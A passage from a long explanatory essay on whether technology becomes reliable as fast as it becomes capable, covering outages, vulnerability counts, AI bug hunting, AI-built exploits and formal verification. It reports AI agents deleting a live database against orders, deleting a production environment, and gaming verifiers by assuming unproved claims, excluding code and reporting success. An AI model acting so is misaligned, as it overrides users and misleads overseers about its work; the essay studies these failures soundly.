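| Cost of a very bad failure | Hundreds of lives | About $170 billion at Fukushima | Seven lives and a spacecraft |
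| Main investigators | National agencies, usually separate from airlines | Regulators, the industry's own institute and special inquiries | A presidential commission, then a board convened by NASA |

Airlines had the best conditions for learning from accidents and showed the clearest improvement. They fly thousands of similar aircraft, so a lesson from one accident applies to many other planes, and most accidents leave witnesses and an aircraft to examine. Comparing only three technologies can't show how much each of these advantages mattered, but differences within aviation provide a little more evidence.

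Barnett divided countries into three groups by their safety records. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest, although airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers. Safety therefore requires training, maintenance and oversight as well as good designs.

Independent investigation probably helps too, but the evidence is mixed. IATA found that countries had properly completed only 63% of the accident reports required for 2019–2023. Africa had the lowest share, at 19%, and the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours had the highest share, at 81%, and their accident rate in 2025 was still twice the world average.

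Many people died while these industries learned to prevent accidents. Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million jet departures since 1959, which killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others. Those totals exclude Soviet-built jets, so the true death toll is higher. Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. The two fatal Space Shuttle accidents killed 14 people.

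Whether safety kept pace depends on the measure. In aviation, the accident rate fell fast enough that deaths fell too, even though far more people fly. Nuclear accidents became less frequent, but because a single disaster can outweigh all the others combined, nobody can show from the record that their expected cost per year has fallen. The Shuttle flew 87 times without a loss between Challenger and Columbia, but a run that long had about a 27% chance of happening even if the risk had stayed at one in 68 per flight. NASA may well have made the Shuttle safer, but nobody can establish that from the flight record alone.

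## Whether everyday software is becoming more reliable

Governments count plane crashes and reactor accidents, but nobody keeps a comparable record of software failures in offices, phones and websites. Most of these failures end when someone restarts a machine. The evidence on whether everyday software is becoming more reliable is therefore partial, and comes from large outages, discovered vulnerabilities and the quality of new code.

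### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million of its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that this was under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but the crashed computers included some that hospitals and airlines needed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a fault that had been in its Falcon software since February. Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike often sends it small files describing new patterns to look for, without changing the program itself. That February, engineers added a type of pattern with 21 fields, each to be compared with a value from the computer, but the code that collected the values supplied only 20.

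The mismatch did no harm at first, because the early files had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value instead. The program looked for a 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Falcon also starts early when a computer boots, and many machines crashed again at every restart until someone repaired them by hand.

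CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but all 12 of its automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A separate program checked each new file on the wrong assumption that Falcon would receive 21 values. Falcon also lacked a *bounds check*, which tests whether a list is long enough before the program reads from it. CrowdStrike added the check six days after the crash.

Microsoft's certification programme didn't catch the fault either. It tests each new version of Falcon with the pattern files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike regards later files as configuration data, not code.

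CrowdStrike also sent the file to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the affected computers and waited for reports of trouble, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

### The cloud outages of 2025

Cloud companies run software and store data for thousands of other businesses, so one fault can stop many services at once. Several of the largest cloud companies had serious outages in 2025 and published accounts of the causes.

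Google's outage on 12 June began with code that the company had added two weeks earlier to the system that checks customers' requests. The code could not handle a blank field. Google had released it region by region but did not find the flaw, because no policy in use had triggered the new code. Then someone entered a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed in every region.

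Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of websites, had a similar failure on 18 November. A change to a database doubled the length of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors and sends to its whole network every few minutes. The file then exceeded a fixed length limit in the program that read it, and the program stopped. Less than three weeks later, another change that reached the whole network at once caused a shorter outage.

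In all these cases except perhaps the last, a fault lay dormant until new data triggered it, much as happened at CrowdStrike. The companies had learned to release new code gradually, but they were less careful with data that could crash the code just as easily.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 20 October had a different cause, a race condition, which is the same kind of timing fault that gave patients overdoses in the Therac-25. Several copies of a program kept the internet addresses of an AWS database service up to date. One copy ran slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one, just before another copy deleted the old lists. This left the database service with no address, so other systems couldn't connect to it. AWS restored the service in about three hours, but the knock-on problems lasted most of the day. A customer who lost service for 15 hours would have had 99.83%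 availability for the year, which is below three nines even if nothing else went wrong.

A few famous outages can't show whether outages are becoming more common. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, regularly surveys the people who run them. In 2020, 78% reported an outage in the previous three years, and by 2024 this had fallen to 53%. This is encouraging, but the survey includes power cuts and cooling failures, so it is weak evidence about software in particular. It also doesn't weight outages by how many people they affect. A company that moves its work to AWS may have fewer outages than it did on its own servers, but it will have them at the same time as thousands of other companies.

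### Why counts of vulnerabilities mislead

Vulnerabilities have a much fuller public record than outages. Most receive a number in an international list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The list grew by roughly 6,000 entries in 2016 and 40,000 in 2024. Over this period, people also wrote more software, more researchers searched it for vulnerabilities, and more organisations gained the right to issue CVE numbers, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that software is becoming less secure.

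The CVE count can mean little because it depends on how a software maker groups bugs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to group many of the memory faults its own staff found under one CVE number. In Firefox 150, released in April 2026, three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs, with 154 under one of them, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. By Firefox 159, released in October, Mozilla was giving each such bug its own number, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). Under the new rule, the same 316 bugs would have added 316 CVEs to the count instead of three.

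Counting individual bugs solves that problem, but the count can still rise because people search harder. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* gives 61 for February 2026, 76 for March and 423 for April. Mozilla had started using AI to search Firefox, and many of the bugs had been there for years, so the increase does not mean that Firefox became 15 times as faulty.

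### Whether old code becomes more secure

In *Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used a better method than counting all new reports. They worked out when each vulnerability had entered the code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, and tracked over seven and a half years the ones already present in an early version.

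People reported fewer of these old vulnerabilities over time, and the decline was statistically significant but slow. The median old vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years after the study began. Old, unaltered code made up 61% of the final version, and 62% of all vulnerabilities reported during the study had been there from the start.

The study supports the view that code becomes more secure if people keep repairing it and mostly leave the rest alone. But it can't fully separate this effect from changes in how people searched for vulnerabilities. Reports might also fall because researchers have found everything their current methods can find, in which case a better method would turn up many more vulnerabilities.

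### What memory-safe languages changed

Google's experience with Android, its phone operating system, suggests that changing how people write new code can work faster. Many serious vulnerabilities are *memory-safety* faults, mistakes in handling memory that are easy to make in C and C++. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these faults by refusing to compile the program or by stopping it while it runs.

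Google began writing most new Android code in these safer languages but left most of the old code unchanged. It reported that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%, and then to below 20% in 2025.

It may seem surprising that this worked while so much old C and C++ remained. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. It estimated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is steady, the number halves every

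5 / log<sub>2</sub> 7.4 ≈ 1.7 years to 5 / log<sub>2</sub> 3.4 ≈ 2.8 years,

which is close to the 2.6 years that Ozment and Schechter found as a minimum for OpenBSD. A company that stops adding memory-safety faults can therefore expect most of the old ones to go away within a decade through ordinary maintenance.

These are Google's own figures, but a fall in the count is more convincing than a rise would be, because Google had no obvious reason to search less. Its comparison of programming languages is less reliable, because people have had much longer to find faults in the older C and C++ code. In 2025 it reported about one memory-safety vulnerability in five million lines of Rust, caught before release, compared with roughly a thousand per million lines of C and C++. The true difference is probably smaller, but it would have to be far smaller to change the conclusion.

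Memory safety also doesn't prevent outages. The program that failed at Cloudflare in November was written in Rust. It detected that the file was too long, but its programmers had given it no better response than to stop. Stopping protected it from attackers who might exploit a memory fault, but customers' websites still went down.

Mozilla helped create Rust, but Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the company can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. It therefore has a strong reason to look for the faults that remain.

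### How Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with AI

Mozilla had earlier tried to find vulnerabilities with language models such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical. In early 2026, its engineers built a system that required the model to prove its claims. They told the model that a particular file contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and write a test that triggered it. The model could then run the test. For memory faults, a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detected whether the test had worked, and if it hadn't, the model kept trying.

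In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead reported fewer than 15 false positives. Most occurred because the model changed a condition that an attacker could not, such as a setting meant for testing.

The first search used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, and led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. A search with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code to the wider effort.

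One of the faults had been in the code for 20 years, in the part that handles a document format called XSLT. Another was in a 16-bit counter, which a web page could overflow by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table. *Fuzzers*, programs that test software with huge numbers of random or unusual inputs, had missed this fault for years. The overflow is a real example of the discontinuity that Parnas described.

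An attacker usually can't take over a computer with a single "high severity" bug, because Firefox runs each website inside a *sandbox*, which restricts what the page's code can do to the rest of the machine. The attacker usually needs one bug to gain control inside the sandbox and another to get out. In previous years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects in the browser, so Mozilla froze those objects by default. Mozilla found that the AI model tried the same route many times and always failed.

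### Are the faults running out?

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could eventually find them all. Attackers have traditionally had the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to find every one. A bug that takes an expert months to find is worth the effort to a rich attacker, but no defender can spend months on every part of a browser. If AI makes every bug easy to find, this advantage shrinks. Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an excellent human researcher could not have found.

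A fixed program does have a finite number of faults, but Firefox isn't fixed. Suppose that developers add *a* new faults each month and find a fraction *f* of the existing ones. The number of faults *F* stops changing when

*F* = (1 − *f*)*F* + *a*,

which gives *F* = *a*/*f*. If developers add 20 faults a month and find 10% of the rest, the total settles at 200. If AI doubles the share they find, the total falls to 100. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code, with as many faults per line as before, the total goes back to 200.

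Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that cheaper coding will make programs ever larger, and that there is no reason to believe AI will catch every exploitable error in them. They also think automated searches for these errors help attackers at least as much as defenders. Mozilla concedes part of this in a footnote. It warns that AI-assisted development could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could then become harder to find as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

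Later releases offer weak evidence. Mozilla said in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Five months later, Tamindir counted 167 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159, 108 of them high-severity. Mozilla's team reported 102 of the 167, and OpenAI reported 41. In November, OpenAI claimed that another of its models had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

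Over equal periods, Mozilla's count of internal bugs fell by about a third after Firefox 150. The count per major release fell further, from 316 to 102, but Mozilla had halved the time between major releases, and some fixes went out in smaller updates between them. The supply of undiscovered bugs may be shrinking, but after eight months of searching, new models were still finding bugs that earlier ones had missed.

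Firefox is also better placed than most software. Jacobs, in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, reports a warning from Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, that many open-source maintainers have neither access to the best models nor the time to deal with the bugs those models find. Much of the internet depends on programs that one or two volunteers maintain. Bad AI reports had already created a lot of work for some of them. Maruccia, in *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs*, notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was among the projects that had to discourage or ban AI-generated contributions after people hoping for rewards flooded them with poor ones.

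### Whether fixes reach users before attackers use them

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can repair the faults and get the repairs to users quickly.

The condition matters because a repair can reveal the fault. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a change before most users have installed it and use it to work out what was wrong with the old version. Security researchers call the delay between a fix becoming public and users installing it the *patch gap*. Attackers have known about it for decades, but exploiting it used to take considerable skill.

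Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested whether this was still true. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the task to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For each attack, it had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version of Firefox came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files from their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

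In the attacks on the most recent versions, GLM 5.3 had to combine a published fix with a separate vulnerability that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that vulnerability to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159, so later attacks should be harder. The researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including on building a realistic test environment. They spent about the same trying to attack Google's browser, Chrome, and failed. They don't claim to know whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

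But the test shows that Schneier's condition did not hold for Firefox in autumn 2026. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and a week is much longer than 12 hours. Some users then wait days or weeks to install an update.

Mozilla has responded by changing how it publishes fixes. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla again keeps some tests secret until the update is out, because a test that confirms a fix can also show an attacker how to trigger the fault. Mozilla also plans to publish fixes to different layers of protection at different times, so that an attacker who learned about a fault inside the sandbox would have no new clue about how to escape the sandbox. It had not announced when this would begin, and it doesn't want the plan to delay fixes.

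Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. Firefox is probably safer as a result for people who update promptly, but those who don't may be worse off than before, because each published fix gives attackers a clue about how to attack older versions.

### What AI does to new code

The balance between finding faults and adding them depends on the quality of the code people now write with AI. Early studies gave some reason for concern. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but this advantage faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by about 40%, and both increases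 lasted.

A warning doesn't necessarily lead to a failure, and a project that grows faster will collect more warnings even if the quality of its code stays the same. Projects also weren't randomly assigned to use Cursor, so those that adopted it may have differed from those that didn't, although the comparison with similar projects reduces this problem. More importantly, the tools have improved greatly since the study. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the newest models' code than about what happens when people produce code faster than they can review it.

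Surveys by Google's DORA research group found similar results. In 2024, teams that used more AI tended to have less stable software releases. In 2025, they tended to release software faster but still have more problems with those releases. These are correlations based on what developers said about their own teams.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod worry that programmers who rely on AI to write and repair code may gradually lose the knowledge and skill to do it themselves, and then have nobody to turn to when the AI fails. This problem would show up in how long people took to recover from a serious failure, and a falling number of bugs would not reveal it.

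### Outages that involved AI agents

AI agents can also cause failures directly, by changing systems that are already in use. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it not to make changes. The customer recovered the data. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion, and the company began to keep test databases separate from live ones.

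Other cases are disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December, after deciding to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon acknowledged the interruption but blamed an employee's access settings, which had given the tool broader permissions than intended. The accounts could both be true, since Kiro needed those permissions to delete the environment, but a person with the same permissions might not have chosen to delete it.

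Companies will face this question more often if they let agents respond to outages. Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who studies software incidents, expects some to do so. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he accepts that agents will probably fix many problems without help, but he worries about the rare problem that is too complicated for them. An agent might make such a problem worse and keep trying to fix it. The people who eventually stepped in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent had done since, perhaps while the agent was still undoing their repairs.

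Hochstein's scenario is a forecast. He gives no example of it happening to a company's agents during an outage, but he compares it to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. As Boeing later did with MCAS, a company could limit how many times an agent may act and give its engineers a quick way to cut off the agent's access.

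## What mathematical proof of software can and cannot guarantee

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program meets its specification. It can establish that the program has no remaining faults of the kinds the specification rules out. Mozilla's engineers can't establish that by searching Firefox for faults, however long they search.

Proof may be the best hope for making software reliable as fast as it becomes powerful. It covers every input, including the rare ones that testers miss and attackers look for, and it doesn't require billions of hours of failure-free running. Proved parts also combine more reliably. A process with a hundred steps that are each 99% reliable will usually fail somewhere, but if engineers prove that every step always does its job and that the steps fit together, the whole process works too. The main obstacle used to be the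 cost of having experts write proofs by hand, but AI systems can now write many of them.

### A proof about a very small program

Suppose a program has to find the largest number in a list. It starts with the first number as its candidate and reads through the rest. Whenever it reads a number larger than the candidate, that number becomes the new candidate. At the end of the list, it returns the candidate.

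The specification says that the answer must appear in the list, and that no number in the list may be larger than the answer.

To prove that the program meets this specification, an engineer finds a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. Here the statement is that the candidate is the largest number so far. It is true at the start, when the program has read only one number. Suppose it is true after *k* numbers and the program reads another, *x*. If *x* is larger than the candidate, it is larger than every earlier number, and the program makes it the candidate. If *x* is not larger, the old candidate is still the largest. Either way the statement is true after *k* + 1 numbers, so it is true when the list ends, however long the list is.

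Engineers write such proofs in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof can take years, but a small program can check it. The checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). People have to trust the checker but not whoever wrote the proof. If an AI model produces a hundred wrong proofs and one right one, the checker will accept only the right one.

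The checker can't check whether the specification is what people wanted. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this example in which the specification accepts any answer that isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 meets that specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

### seL4 and CompCert

Experts have proved much larger programs correct. The best known is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 of assembly code. The proof has roughly 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 435 lines of C per person-year. At the same rate, the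 100 million lines in a modern car would take about 230,000 person-years, although much of the effort on seL4 went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

The proof shows that seL4's C code does what its specification requires, which rules out crashes and undefined behaviour, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) explains. But the developers assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in hardware.

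CompCert, a C compiler by the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and colleagues, addresses the assumption that the compiler works correctly. A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into incorrect machine code. Leroy's proof shows that the code CompCert produces behaves as the original program should. In 2009 he estimated that the work took about 42,000 lines and three person-years.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested how much this proof guaranteed in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If the compiled versions gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently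 produced wrong code for others.

In CompCert, the errors that produced wrong code were outside the verified part. Some were in the front end, which reads the program before the verified stages begin. Others arose because CompCert's model of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's middle stages, though they found them in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's developers had fixed the known errors, the researchers found no more wrong-code errors in six years of computing time.

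This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the same tool tested verified and ordinary compilers on the same task. The comparison is slightly biased towards CompCert, because it attempts fewer of the optimisations that cause trouble in other compilers.

### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Verified programs have to exchange data with unverified ones. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified *distributed systems*, in which several computers work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give users wrong results.

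Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed. None was in the verified implementation of the protocols that keep the computers in agreement, where ordinary distributed systems often have bugs.

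Users have to run the unverified code along with the verified part, so a bug in the network code can still crash a server. But the bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code, so engineers know where to test most carefully.

### How well AI models write verified code

In early 2024, proofs by AI were mostly a research curiosity, but success rates have since risen quickly. DafnyBench tests models on small programs that are missing some of the hints a verifier needs, which the model must restore. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model in the original study succeeded on about 68% of programs, and a later one on about 89%.

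Proofs about real systems are harder because each one depends on many others. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a small model, trained on other parts of seL4's proof, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project. The best earlier result on seL4 was 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), which takes 500 proof tasks from real projects, found that success fell most when a proof depended on many layers of earlier definitions.

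Writing the specification, code and proof from a plain description is harder still. *VeriContest* (2026) tested this in May on about a thousand programming-contest problems. The strongest model wrote correct code for 97.51% of them, but a correct specification for only 57.16% and a proof for 13.82%. It succeeded at the whole task 6.76% of the time. Later systems have probably exceeded these rates, since an October paper on the same benchmark is titled *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

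Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, gave AI agents 43 larger projects in August, each with specifications that people had checked. The agents had 90 minutes to write code and prove that it met every specification. The best, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects, while one that used Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight. The best agent met 87.3% of all the individual specifications. A project had 63 specifications on average, so if failures had struck at random, the chance of completing one would have been about

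0.873<sup>63</sup> ≈ 0.0002,

or one in 5,000. The agent actually completed 63% of them, so its failures were heavily concentrated in the hardest projects. In those, many specifications depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found.

Proving that a program gives the right answer also doesn't make it fast enough to use. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an AI system verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. Only six of those passed the original tests, while 44 took too long and two used too much memory.

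### An operating system with proofs by AI

AI agents have also helped to verify xv6, a small but complete operating system for teaching (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*). Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs. The project took two researchers 102 days, which is at most about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

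The two projects differ too much to compare exactly, but the proof of xv6 is in some ways more detailed. It starts from the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and it covers eight processor cores running at once and power failures at any moment. The researchers did much of the planning themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

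One of the theorems guarantees that when a user types the command "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. It doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, so a computer that did nothing would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to check that it does respond. They also did not prove that one program can't spy on another's data.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel. In one, a user could create so many links to a file that a counter overflowed, and deleting a link then crashed the system. In another, xv6 failed to switch on a feature that real processors should leave off at startup. Engineers had missed this because they had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and the emulator switched the feature on itself. The proof also revealed a bug in the official model of the processor.

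The checker verifies the 1.3 million lines, so no one has to read them. But people still have to make sure the theorem means what they intend. Its statement depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions and another 21,000 lines that describe the processor.

At one stage, a theorem about crash recovery was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers found out only when they asked whether all the remaining work was finished.

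### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp, who works for a German security company, describes similar problems in security software. He had AI agents write and verify nearly 78,000 lines of code, including encryption and network protocols. One encryption scheme took about six hours of his supervision, compared with six weeks for a junior developer doing comparable work. He estimates that the cost fell by a factor of 20 to 40, but the estimate rests on a single comparison.

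The verifier confirmed all 49,280 statements it had to prove. For some of the simpler encryption methods, the proofs showed that the code computes the right result. For most of the rest, they showed only that the code won't fail while running, for instance because a number overflows. In a program for secure remote login, an agent swapped two inputs to the formula that produces encryption keys. Every proof still passed, because nobody had specified the correct order. Philipp discovered the mistake when the program could not exchange encrypted messages with a standard one.

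The agents also found ways round the verifier. When one could not prove something, it told the verifier to assume it and reported success. Philipp banned this, but agents then excluded parts of the code from the proof. In Ye and colleagues' tests, graders rejected 14% of the best agent's unproved specifications because it had cheated.

A verifier's acceptance rate can be misleading. Vempaty and colleagues repeated another group's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of simple tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what their results should be, so the verifier had proved little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. Their own system requires such a reference, but between 11% and 15% of its verified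 programs still failed hidden tests.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Many verifiers rely on large, complicated programs called solvers, and a bug in a solver could make it accept a false statement. The project had agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write verified checkers for the solvers' answers. The agents' own tests passed even when their work was wrong, and it took independent reviews and tests to find the errors. One agent did find and report that some of its own tests were worthless, including one that compared no files because it had the wrong file names. The paper concludes that "only checks they [the agents] cannot influence are evidence."

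### Specifications that run as tests

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod propose an approach between ordinary testing and full proof. They want programmers to write specifications that a computer can run as *test oracles*, which check whether a program's behavior was allowed.

For the largest-number program, an oracle would take a list and an answer, then check that the answer is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger. Programmers could use it to check the program's answers on millions of random lists without working out the right answers themselves. They could also use it to find mistakes in the specification. If it accepted 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, they would know that the specification was missing something.

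An oracle can also check a program's internal state as it runs. Programmers write a function that translates the state into a simpler description, such as "these files exist", and check after each step that the description changed as it should. They can begin with a partial specification of existing code, improve the specification and the code through testing, and attempt a proof only where they need more certainty. They can use the same specification at each stage.

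The idea dates from the 1970s. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think it failed to catch on partly because some advocates of proof, starting with Dijkstra, presented it as an alternative to testing. They say programmers can begin now with ordinary programming languages. Full proof needs more groundwork, including precise definitions of the languages and processors that programs depend on.

Running a specification as a test can't cover every input, so it doesn't offer the certainty of a proof. But it would probably have caught many of the errors in Philipp's and Vempaty's examples, and far more programmers could use it.

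### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from ordinary programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
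- A *verifier* proves that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover a set of traffic situations, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. Outside those situations, a backup system would enforce a smaller set of essential rules. If the verifier could check the AI's actions before the AI took them, nobody would need to understand its internal workings.

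One objection is that nobody knows how to specify "harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a simpler measure instead, but a capable system might satisfy that measure while still doing damage.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that many useful specifications are narrower. A machine that makes DNA could provably refuse to make certain pathogens. Engineers don't need to define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera to specify that a car must not hit anyone. AI could also help write and criticise specifications. They add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is true, but other approaches don't promise a guarantee,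 so an imperfect specification undermines them less.

Andrew Dickson raised another objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 LessWrong post. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that people can't model or measure complicated things such as the human body well enough to get strong guarantees about the physical world.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

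(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This helps over short periods, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If there is one step per second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the guaranteed probability of avoiding harm is about 92% for a day and 7% for 30 days. The true probability could be much higher, since many errors would do no harm, but the proof wouldn't show it.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, which suggests that accurate models of it are possible. But a plan needs accurate predictions only about the things it depends on, and the AI can adjust the plan when something goes wrong, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might cause harm.

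Proof also can't show whether the specification is right for the wider system. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on AI safety in general, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) emphasise that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Engineers could probably have proved that the 737 MAX's MCAS software did what Boeing specified, but that would not have prevented the two crashes.

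Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The clearest progress has been on the verifier. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and the work on xv6 suggests they were right. World models and specifications for general-purpose AI have advanced much less, and nobody appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

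A more modest goal is to prove something about the software that contains an AI system. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest proving that a hypervisor, a program that keeps other programs on the same machine separate, securely isolates untrusted AI components. Such a proof doesn't require a definition of harm. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already proved something similar on a small scale. A user can run any program in xv6's sandbox without endangering the kernel, and the program can't change files unless the user has given it access. But the program can still print anything on the screen, and the proof doesn't cover what people do after reading the output.

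## Whether AI systems become reliable as fast as they become capable

Developers mostly have to learn how well an AI system works by running it and counting its successes and failures, because a proof about the software around the AI doesn't show how well the AI itself works. They have many of these counts for *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. The counts show that agents succeed much more often than they did two years ago, but researchers disagree about whether this makes them reliable.

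### How a trained model differs from written software

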